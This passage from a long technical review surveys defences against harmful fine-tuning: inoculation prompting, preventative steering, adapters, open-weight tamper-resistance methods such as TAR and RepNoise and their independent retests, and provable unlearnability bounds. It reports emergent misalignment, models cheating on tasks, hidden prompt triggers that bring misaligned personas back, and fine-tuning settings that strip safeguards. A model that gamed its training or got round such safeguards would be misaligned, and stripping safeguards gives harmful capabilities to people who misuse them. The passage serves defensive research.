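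An inoculation prompt is more like protective noise than a security vector is. Like the noise, it changes the training inputs, makes the correct output easier to predict and is absent at test time. This comparison is an inference from how the methods work. Only Zhou et al. start from unlearnable examples, while Wichers et al. and Tan et al. explain their results in terms of elicitation and surprise.

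Anthropic has already used the method in production training, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75–90% (cited in Riché, Tan and colleagues, *Inoculation Adapters*, 2026).

But the instruction's wording matters a lot. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". An instruction can also block useful learning. In the GPT-4.1 mini test, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. In early experiments, longer training weakened the protection in two settings.

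### What the model learns behind the prompt

If a model has learned nothing about an unwanted behaviour, a new prompt should not bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with models that looked safe in standard evaluations. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" then led to misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model but not from the original.

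A second experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on this mix without inoculation gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the training instruction was restored. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

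Liu and colleagues found that protective noise in images can likewise act as a trigger at test time. In both cases the network has learned to connect the added feature with the output, so it has learned something. A data owner doesn't mind this, but a company that deploys an inoculated model has to worry about users who write a similar prompt.

Training on the model's own answers helps somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them with the same prompt. When tested with that prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. In a further test, however, the approach did not help Qwen3-32B.

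### Preventative steering

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning:

h̃ = h + εv.

Here h is the output of one layer and ε sets the strength. The vector v, called a persona vector, is the average activation when the model shows a trait minus the average when it shows the opposite. The usual explanation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats, is that the vector makes it unnecessary for the model to shift in that direction to fit the data.

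In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation and compared steering with inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and used a language model to score the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. To compare the methods when they interfered with other learning by a similar amount, they also trained on a version of the data in capital letters and set each method's strength so that the model learned about half as much capitalisation as it did without a defence.

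| Measure | No defence | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training on intense examples | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Evil score after training on moderate examples | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Answers in capitals after training on capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on the malicious answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |

The two methods protect about equally well here, and both make the harmless trait, the capitals, much harder to learn. Stronger settings prevent nearly all of the evil behaviour but also block the capitals. Each example in the inoculation runs used one of three prompts, chosen at random, and a single fixed prompt would have protected more strongly.

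The last row doesn't fit the usual explanation, because steering raised the loss. Steering lowered the loss at strengths below about 1, but protection kept improving well beyond that, and the evil score fell to 2.8 at a strength of 9. This matches the one-weight example with a large s. The steering vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training pushes the model away from the trait. After training, the steered model's own activations were further from the evil direction than the original model's. The inoculated model's activations had moved slightly towards that direction, and the undefended model's had moved further towards it.

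Overshooting has a practical advantage when a model is already evil. Grant and colleagues also took such a model and trained it further on the same kind of data. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered its score by 61 points, while the three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point.

A single direction can't fully explain how these defences work, though. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the evil vector, steering still worked, but less well, and inoculation prompting worked as well as before. Results also vary by trait and model. Steering hardly prevented the Qwen model from learning to make up facts (it scored 86.0, compared with 99.3 without a defence). On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompts.

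### Adapters for new abilities

An inoculation prompt can only bring out what a model is already able and willing to do, which is a problem if the aim is to keep the model from learning a hazardous skill. Riché and colleagues avoid this problem by training a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, freezing the adapter during the main fine-tuning and then discarding it. This is nearly the same design as Zhou and colleagues' security vectors, but Riché and colleagues present it as an extension of inoculation prompting, so the connection is again an inference.

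In their clearest test, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 French answers written in a letter cipher that it could not produce on request. They wanted the model to learn French without the cipher. An instruction that spelled out the cipher's rules did not stop the model from learning it, but with the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher. A cipher is only a stand-in for a hazardous skill, but this is the most relevant result here for hazardous capabilities because the model had to learn something new.

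Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the adapter kept more. The averages are too uncertain to show how large the advantage over other methods is. A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection, which suggests that the protection comes from the trait stored in the adapter. Inoculation prompts left new triggers in three set-ups, and the basic adapter left none in those three. In two of them, an automated search for harmful prompts found none that worked better on the adapter-trained models than on the originals.

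### Who runs the training

All these methods require the protector to control the training run. They change the training procedure A but not the starting weights θ0. The protector has to switch on the addition before the first step, keep it fixed during training, and remove it after the last step.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do this. The customer uploads data, and the company runs the training and keeps the model on its own servers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using security vectors in such services. The company can also cap the learning rate, which would address the main weakness in their tests. But it would have to apply the protection to harmless customers too, since it often can't tell whose data are harmful. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they used inoculation prompts on clean data, but in one of two tests the model became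 worse at following instructions.

A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service can still choose the training data and, later, the prompts. Conditional misalignment is therefore a bigger problem for the service than for a developer training its own model on flawed data, which is the case Wichers and colleagues designed inoculation prompting for. A separate adapter seems safer for a fine-tuning service, because the customer never gets the adapter and can't reproduce its effect with a short prompt. But whoever protects the model must first build an adapter that carries the harmful behaviour. For weapons knowledge, that would mean collecting the hazardous data and training on them.

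Someone who publishes open weights has no such control. A trainer can download θ0 and fine-tune it without the security vector, so the model learns as if it were unprotected. Releasing the vector too, or merging it into the weights, would make matters worse, because anyone could then get harmful answers without fine-tuning. Protective noise stays in a photograph when someone copies it, and TAR and RepNoise are meant to build resistance into the released weights so that it also stays with every copy.

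## Do weight-level defences hold when the fine-tuning changes?

Developers design weight-level defences around fine-tuning runs they choose themselves, and they usually choose the tests too. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it differently. In 2025 and 2026, four groups retested defences that had done well in their developers' tests, changing the fine-tuning, sometimes only slightly.

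### Rerunning the tests of TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first repeated the developers' own tests. For RepNoise they used the released model and the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. The original code always presented the examples in the same order, so it gave the same result every time. The published results fell within the range of five shuffled runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the same training produced from an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

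The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported three fine-tuning runs of 1,000 steps on hazardous biology text. Two had left the model's WMDP biosecurity score near chance, and one had raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, using an updated model at the developers' request. In all three cases, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

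They then replaced the developers' fine-tuning code with a widely used public library and kept the settings the same. The results became more consistent, and the RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, changing only the learning-rate schedule made fine-tuning reliably restore most of the WMDP score, where before it had sometimes failed.

The schedule result also suggests why TAR had looked so strong. In the original runs, the gradients were extremely large for the first few steps and the trainer's loss jumped. Under the new schedule, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Qi and colleagues suspect that the oversized updates in the original runs damaged the model and kept its score low. If so, the long plateau in TAR's training loss came largely from an unstable start that a trainer can avoid, and it is weak evidence that the knowledge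 is hard to recover.

TAR's developers had already found that LoRA removed most of the protection, but averaging obscured this in their main results. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the average covered 28 fine-tuning runs, of which 20 used the same dataset with different settings and only two used LoRA. If 26 runs ended at 25% and two at 60%, the average would be only 27.5%.

The claims for TAR have become more modest. Qi and colleagues describe a claim that TAR resists fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps, but Tamirisa and colleagues wrote "hundreds of steps" in their 2025 abstract.

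### Knowledge that was still there

A model can score low on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to show knowledge it has. The first released TAR model scored about 25% when the test used a bare question format and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from its full replies. The model then scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

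The updated TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse on ordinary tasks when tested on a wider range of them than the developers had used, and it answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

As a second check, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless data, reasoning that if a model has really lost some information, training on data without that information should not bring it back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. For TAR, they used the text its developers had used to preserve the model's useful knowledge, and the WMDP score largely recovered.

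Not all harmless data have this effect. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that training on economics texts raised the WMDP score by only two points. Still, people with no bad intentions could undo a safeguard without noticing. The effect also weakens the case that either method removes knowledge, since the defensive training must have hidden at least part of it instead.

### Nine kinds of tampering

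Reruns of two methods leave open whether other defences do better. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released, including a TAR model. The nine kinds of tampering were:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless data;
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data;
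- harmful fine-tuning in several languages;
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combine harmful training examples with the sort of prompts people use to get around refusals;
- changes to the model's internal representations while it is running, with no training.

For each pair of model and method, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply with a harmful request specifically and convincingly. The search kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value.

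All 21 models reached a harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one method. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller experiments suggest that larger models are no more resistant. After LoRA on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the clearest benefit among the released defences. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's general ability and lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. For malicious methods, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

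Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Qwen3-8B. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70.

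These versions used the default settings from the original papers, which may not suit every model. So Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened form of LoRA fine-tuning with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They then repeated the search for the best fine-tuning settings against the tuned defences. Tuning Booster lowered harmfulness after the weakened fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and tuning TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA, no version of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82.

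The tuned defences might therefore protect a user whose ordinary dataset happens to contain a few harmful examples. They could also help a company that offers fine-tuning, if it limits the number of steps and filters the data. Neither case involves a determined trainer with a copy of the weights.

### The learning-rate sweep

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, changed one setting at a time, whereas the search in that study changed many at once. They fine-tuned models on hazardous biology material at five learning rates and counted the steps until the WMDP biosecurity score passed 60%, up to a limit of about 510. They tested ten earlier methods, nine of which change the weights of a finished model, mostly to remove hazardous knowledge. The tenth filters the pretraining data.

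The table shows results for the nine weight-level methods at three of the rates, averaged over three seeds. Where a model had not reached 60% by step 510, the third column shows its score at that step as a percentage.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Slowest rate | 5 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 20 steps |
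| RR | 25.1% | 300 steps | 33 steps | 23 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 63 steps | 30 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| SAM-unlearning | 27.5% | 45.6% | 73 steps | 63 steps |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 223 steps | 50 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 steps | 66 steps |

The averages for RR at the slowest rate and GradDiff at the middle rate probably each include a run that never reached 60%, since the three runs varied so widely.

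A developer who tested only the slowest rate would overestimate the defences. Seven of the nine methods would count as having held, but only because the 60% threshold is above the 48.2% that the unprotected model scored at the start. By step 510, the models protected with RMU, NPO and SimNPO had already passed that starting score. TAR was the only method with which the score had barely moved.

Even TAR's result may only mean that the run was too short. The optimiser in these tests changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the number of steps multiplied by the rate gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. At the middle rate, which is five times the slowest, the TAR model took 126 steps to reach 60%. That is equivalent to 630 steps at the slowest rate, but the run at that rate stopped after 510. A short run can't explain the results for RMU or RepNoise,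 which took the equivalent of only 200 slowest-rate steps at the middle rate but had not reached 60% after 510 steps at the slowest. Numerical precision may be part of the reason. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at all below this slowest rate, because the updates are too small to have an effect.

At the highest rate, every method failed within the limit, though several slowed the trainer down. The TAR model needed more than six times as many steps as the unprotected one, partly because it started 19 points lower and had further to go to reach 60%. Fine-tuning a model of this size for 66 steps also takes little compute.

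TAR did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own, where the trainer's loss stayed high for about 500 steps. The protected models were different, since Rosati and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the developers used the earlier Llama-3.

### Training for longer

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues set out to vary only the fine-tuning budget. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models, then fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They used three learning rates, giving 72 runs on protected models, and fine-tuned the undefended originals in the same way. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 harmful requests, again with StrongREJECT, and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

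In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Because some increases could be very small, comparing protected models with undefended ones is more informative than counting the runs that ended higher. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference there. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same range of training as in the undefended model.

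Results on the other models varied more. These four runs all used the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

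With Vaccine, the trainer got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to destroy a model's abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm, but here capability fell by only seven points.

VAA on Qwen3 did leave the trainer without a useful model. The model's 25.5% on the ability tests is close to guessing, since three of the four tests offer four options per question. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates, the one clear exception to the general erosion. But the protected Zephyr scored only 42.5% on general ability before any harmful fine-tuning, compared with 66.4% for the original, so few people would want to use it. VAA gave no comparable protection to Llama-3.1, where its result was similar to those of the other defences.

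Zloczower and colleagues used one seed, one dataset and one training objective, so they can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer run or different data. They also built the protected models themselves, which for SAM-unlearning meant taking a method designed to remove weapons knowledge and adapting it to prevent harmful answers.

### Did earlier defences simulate too few steps?

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the PATCHER paper, argues that earlier defences were weak because they simulated too little fine-tuning. The 72 runs don't count against this explanation, since Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step and the other four defences simulate none. TAR, whose developers normally used 64 steps, is the only defence in any of the independent tests that simulates a long fine-tuning run. It gave the largest benefit among the released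 defences in the TamperBench study. At the highest rate in the sweep, it also took slightly more steps to undo than any other weight-level method. Both results give the argument some support.

PATCHER's results also support this. Longer simulations gave better protection, and PATCHER kept its advantage over ordinary safety training at every length of real fine-tuning the developers tested. However, those tests used a fixed number of training examples, and the protection weakened when there were more.

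Other changes to the fine-tuning did more damage. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| What changed in the fine-tuning | Training on safe answers only | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 21% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57% | 45% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 80% | 64% |
| Larger batches of examples | 37% | 31% |
| General instructions in place of mathematics as the harmless data | 49% | 43% |
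| All the harmless data first, then the harmful data | 45% | 31% |
| A different training loss, first setting | 47% | 45% |
| The same loss, second setting | 41% | 42% |

PATCHER leads by 30 points in the standard test. Every change to the fine-tuning cuts that lead to 16 points or less, and a different loss eliminates it. The developers explain that this loss moves the weights in directions the simulation didn't cover. Apart from the first row, which averages five seeds, the figures have no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps mean little.

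Simulating too few fine-tuning steps is only one of several weaknesses. More steps prepare a model for longer fine-tuning of the same kind, but TAR also failed when the seed, schedule or method of fine-tuning changed, and it isn't clear that extra steps would have helped with any of these changes. Zloczower and colleagues add that a developer can't win by training for longer than the trainer, because the trainer sets the budget after seeing the released weights. The four independent tests don't cover PATCHER, which appeared after them, in June 2026.

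### What a sound test needs

Tests should first cover several random seeds, because a trainer can repeat a run and keep the best result. Suppose a given set-up defeats a defence 30% of the time. A developer who tests it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold, but a trainer who runs it five times has about an 83% chance of defeating the defence at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). For the same reason, developers should report the defence's worst result alongside its average.

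The test also needs a range of learning rates wide enough to include those at which the trainer makes the fastest progress, which a few preset values may miss. The TamperBench study searched for settings separately for each model, so every defence was tested against settings chosen to defeat it.

Researchers should plot harmfulness against the training budget. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from older work on adversarial examples: double the attacker's number of steps and check that success does not increase. If it does, the test was too short to support a claim about durability. A curve is also more useful to a developer than a pass-or-fail verdict, because it can show that a defence multiplied the trainer's work by four or six.

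A weak fine-tuning attack can make a defence look strong unless the same attack is also run on an undefended model. With one optimiser, the average attack success rate was only 4.0% for the model defended with PATCHER, but it was just 7.1% for the model with ordinary safety training. The low figure therefore came mostly from fine-tuning that barely worked.

Evaluators need to measure general ability at the same points as harmfulness. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, their search produced a Qwen3-8B model that looked very harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been little use to anyone. Measuring general ability before fine-tuning shows how much the defence itself reduces it for ordinary users, which was a great deal for TAR and for VAA on Zephyr. The WMDP results for the first TAR model are also a reason to use more than one question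 format.

Testing defences this thoroughly takes a lot of computing. Forty trials for each of 21 models and nine kinds of tampering come to 7,560 trials. Zloczower and colleagues ran 324,000 training steps and had their models answer about two million harmful requests, but used only one seed. Qi and colleagues used five seeds but tested only two defences and a handful of settings. Small groups will rarely be able to test everything, so they need to state exactly what they tested.

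Qi and colleagues suggest modelling claims about defences on the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could likewise claim that a model resists LoRA for a specified kind of data, set of learning rates and number of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but tests by other groups found that the best methods resist several hundred.

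Even a thorough test of fine-tuning leaves out other ways to change a model, such as deleting some of its weights. Qi and colleagues point out that RepNoise and TAR were not designed to defend against these.

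## What can be proved about either kind of protection?

A proof can cover a whole class of trainers, including those using methods that don't exist yet, whereas an experiment covers only the training runs that someone tried. How useful the proof is to a protector depends on whether real trainers belong to that class, and on whether the theorem limits the outcome the trainer wants or only a related quantity that is easier to analyse.

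### A certificate for protected images

Ideally, a data owner would know an upper limit on the test accuracy of every network that anyone could train on the protected images. Computing it would mean checking every possible setting of the weights. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) instead compute a limit only for networks whose weights are close to those of a network the protector has trained.

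The protector first trains a surrogate on the protected images. If θ̂ stands for its weights, the certificate covers networks with weights

θ = θ̂ + v + z, where ‖v‖ ≤ r.

Here v is any fixed shift of length at most r, and z is random noise drawn for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For every such v, a network drawn this way has at most the certified accuracy with probability at least q.

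To find the certified accuracy, the protector draws 1,000 noisy copies of the surrogate, with no shift, and measures each one on unaltered test images. A shift could make accurate networks more likely, but with normal noise only to a limited extent. The protector allows for the worst case by looking up a higher quantile than q among the 1,000 accuracies:

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. With q = 0.9, r = 1 and σ = 0.8, q̄ is 0.994. After a further allowance for sampling error, the certified accuracy is the second-highest of the 1,000.

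Wang and colleagues also designed noise to keep this number low. They computed error-minimising noise while randomly disturbing the surrogate's weights, so that the noise would work for any network with weights close to the surrogate's. On CIFAR-10 they report a certified accuracy of 13.72%, after subtracting 0.68 points to compare different kinds of noise fairly. The bound itself is 14.40%.

Unlike random sampling, training can move a network's weights in a useful direction, so it can raise accuracy over a much shorter distance. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with σ = 0.8 a typical random draw lies about 2,650 from the surrogate, in a direction unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 normally on their protected images, then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the original training set while limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose from 11.62% to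 72.37%, and most of the gain was available within a distance of 1, equal to the largest certified shift. The surrogate was much harder to repair, probably because it had been trained to tolerate noisy weights, something an ordinary trainer has no reason to do.

They argue that the certified set includes the networks an ordinary trainer would produce, because ten networks trained from different random starts had similar weights. But a normal distribution gives every setting of the weights some probability, so being in the set does not limit the accuracy of any particular network.

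The fine-tuning test is a poor guide to practical protection, since a trainer with that many clean images could do better by training without the protected ones. Adversarial training is a more serious problem because it needed no clean images and reached 85.03% on the protected data, compared with 84.97% on unaltered data.

The low bound is also hard to interpret for the networks it does cover, because some of the 1,000 copies may have scored badly because of the noise alone. Noise with σ = 0.8 is more than three times as large as the noise the surrogate had learned to tolerate, and enough noise reduces any network to guessing.

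### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, look for a limit that applies to every classifier. If 70% of the images with a certain appearance show cats and 30% show dogs, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error averages this unavoidable error over all images:

E[1 − max p(c | x)], where the maximum runs over the classes c.

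A dataset rarely contains two identical photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate p(c | x) from similar ones. For each image, they average the labels of all the others, weighting each by exp(−distance²/2s²), where s sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They then perturb the images, within a budget of 8/255, in whichever direction raises the estimated Bayes error. They prove that with small enough steps the estimated error cannot end up lower than it began, even if some images must stay unaltered. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

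The proof concerns the estimate, which approaches the true Bayes error only as the dataset grows. One term in the gap between them is proportional to 1/√(nsᵈ), for n images in d dimensions. With s = 0.5 and only 100 dimensions, nsᵈ reaches 1 only with more than 10³⁰ images. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues measure distances between a ResNet-18's features instead of between pixels. Features omit some of the information in an image, so a network that uses the pixels may separate images that the estimate treats as alike.

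A larger problem is that the theorem concerns altered images, whereas the protector wants poor performance on unaltered ones. Suppose cats have a value of +1 on some feature and dogs −1, and the noise moves a quarter of each class to the opposite value. The best classifier for the altered data misclassifies 25% of it. But it still classifies +1 as cat and −1 as dog, so it labels every unaltered image correctly.

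The experiments also suggest that something other than the higher Bayes error causes most of the drop in accuracy. A Bayes error of 24.5% would allow about 75% accuracy on altered data, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored only 28.12% on the unaltered test set. With adversarial training, it scored 74.5%. The theorem does not limit accuracy on unaltered images, so the closeness of this score to 75% means little.

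The 74.5% is about 21 points below what ordinary training reaches on unaltered data. Roughly half of that gap may come from adversarial training itself, which reached only 85% on unaltered data in Wang and colleagues' tests. The radius probably matters too, as it did for other kinds of noise.

Raising the Bayes error has an advantage when only half of the images carry noise. A network trained on such a mixture scored 69.68%, compared with 92.51% when the noise was error-minimising. But training on the unaltered half alone gave 91.16%, so here too a trainer who can identify the altered images would do best to discard them.

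### Why curvature limits the learning rate

For released weights, the available theorems concern how many steps fine-tuning takes. Rosati and colleagues examine what determines this number in the 2026 paper that also contains the sweep of earlier defences. A developer could place the model where training gets stuck at a high loss, but such places are rare in deep networks and hard to find. The developer could also increase the distance to the harmful weights, as in the quadratic example, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. The remaining factor is curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

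Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is ½(a₁θ₁² + a₂θ₂²), where a₁ and a₂ are the curvatures in the two directions. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ₁ by 1 − ηa₁ and θ₂ by 1 − ηa₂. If η is above 2/a₁, θ₁ grows in magnitude with every step and training diverges. The table is for a trainer who chooses η = 1/a₁, which sets θ₁ to zero in one step.

| a₁ | a₂ | Learning rate | Steps to reduce θ₂ by 99% |
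|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 46,050 |

The steep direction forces the trainer to use a low learning rate, which makes progress in the flat direction slow.

Nesterov's accelerated method copes better by adding momentum to gradient descent. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature and θ* the best weights. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the method comes within e of the lowest loss after at most

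√(2L‖θ0 − θ*‖² / e) − 1 steps.

With a squared distance of 50 and e = 0.01, this is 99 steps for L = 1 and 999 for L = 100, so 100 times the curvature means about 10 times the steps. Rosati and colleagues analyse plain gradient descent without assuming a convex loss. Their bound grows with L², so the same increase in curvature means 10,000 times the steps.

These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but they do not prove that a particular fine-tuning run needs that many. If both curvatures in the two-weight example were 100, a trainer could still finish in one step.

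### Spectral deformation

A layer's weights form a matrix that stretches inputs by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. The curvature of a network's loss depends partly on how much its layers stretch their inputs. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature, and this bound rises in proportion to the largest singular value of a chosen layer. The bound can fall to zero if that layer's main directions do not align with those of the calculations around it.

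Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with output b × a and loss ½(ba − 1)². With a = b = 1, the output is 1, the largest curvature of the loss is 2, and training is stable at learning rates below 1. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the output is still 1, but the largest curvature is about a million, and the learning rate has to stay below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶, so if a developer pushes the stability limit below that, the trainer has no learning rate that works.

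Modifying ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than a point, even with α at one billion.

For the main test, Rosati and colleagues started with a Llama-3.1-8B model from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They modified five of its layers, then trained it at the same range of learning rates used to test the earlier defences. They ended a run early if training diverged, which they defined as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With α = 10,000, all runs diverged at every learning rate, after an average of 10 to 13 steps, and the WMDP scores were around 20%.

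They also tried three optimisers that partly account for the shape of the loss and so might cope with steep directions. The required value of α depended on both the optimiser and the task.

| Fine-tuning | Smallest α tested at which every run diverged |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, Sophia optimiser | 1,000 |
| Hazardous biology, AdamW (the usual optimiser) | 2,500 |
| Hazardous biology, AdaHessian optimiser | 10,000 |
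| Hazardous biology, Muon optimiser | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers, AdamW | 1,000,000 |
| LoRA on gpt-oss-20b | 10,000 |

Too small an α can help the trainer. At the slowest rate, the unmodified model needed 293 steps of training on harmful answers to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6. With α = 10,000, the average score was 0.62 after 13 steps, though at least one of the three runs had diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that higher curvature brings larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps stay stable. Since large values of α degrade the model so little, a developer could avoid this problem by making α very large.

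It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Each run stopped once perplexity had doubled, so the tests do not show whether the model could have recovered with more training. It might have, since the jump in loss at the start of the TAR runs turned out to be avoidable.

### Slowing only harmful fine-tuning

SpecDef slows harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study when a developer could slow only the harmful kind. They analyse a simple case in which a model multiplies its input by a matrix θ, and the trainer fits a linear classifier to the result by gradient descent without changing θ. The curvatures then come from the matrix

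θᵀKθ,

where K describes how the data vary in each direction. Speed depends on the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With each step, the squared distance to the best classifier shrinks at least by a factor of 1 − 1/κ, so a large κ allows slow training.

Suppose the data have two features. The harmful data have four times as much variance along the first feature as along the second, and the ordinary data have the reverse, so κ is 4 for both. If θ multiplies the first feature by 4, κ rises to 64 for the harmful data and stays at 4 for the ordinary data. If both datasets varied in the same way, they would have the same κ under every θ, and the developer could not slow training on one without slowing it on the other. Zheng and colleagues add that when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, no θ can maximise one condition number while minimising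 the other.

Hazardous and legitimate biology texts probably share many of their main directions, so selective slowing may be hardest in the areas where developers most want it. Zheng and colleagues report that their method also works on deep image networks, but their theory covers only the linear case, so it doesn't apply to a trainer who changes θ as well as the classifier.

### The cost of restoring fast training

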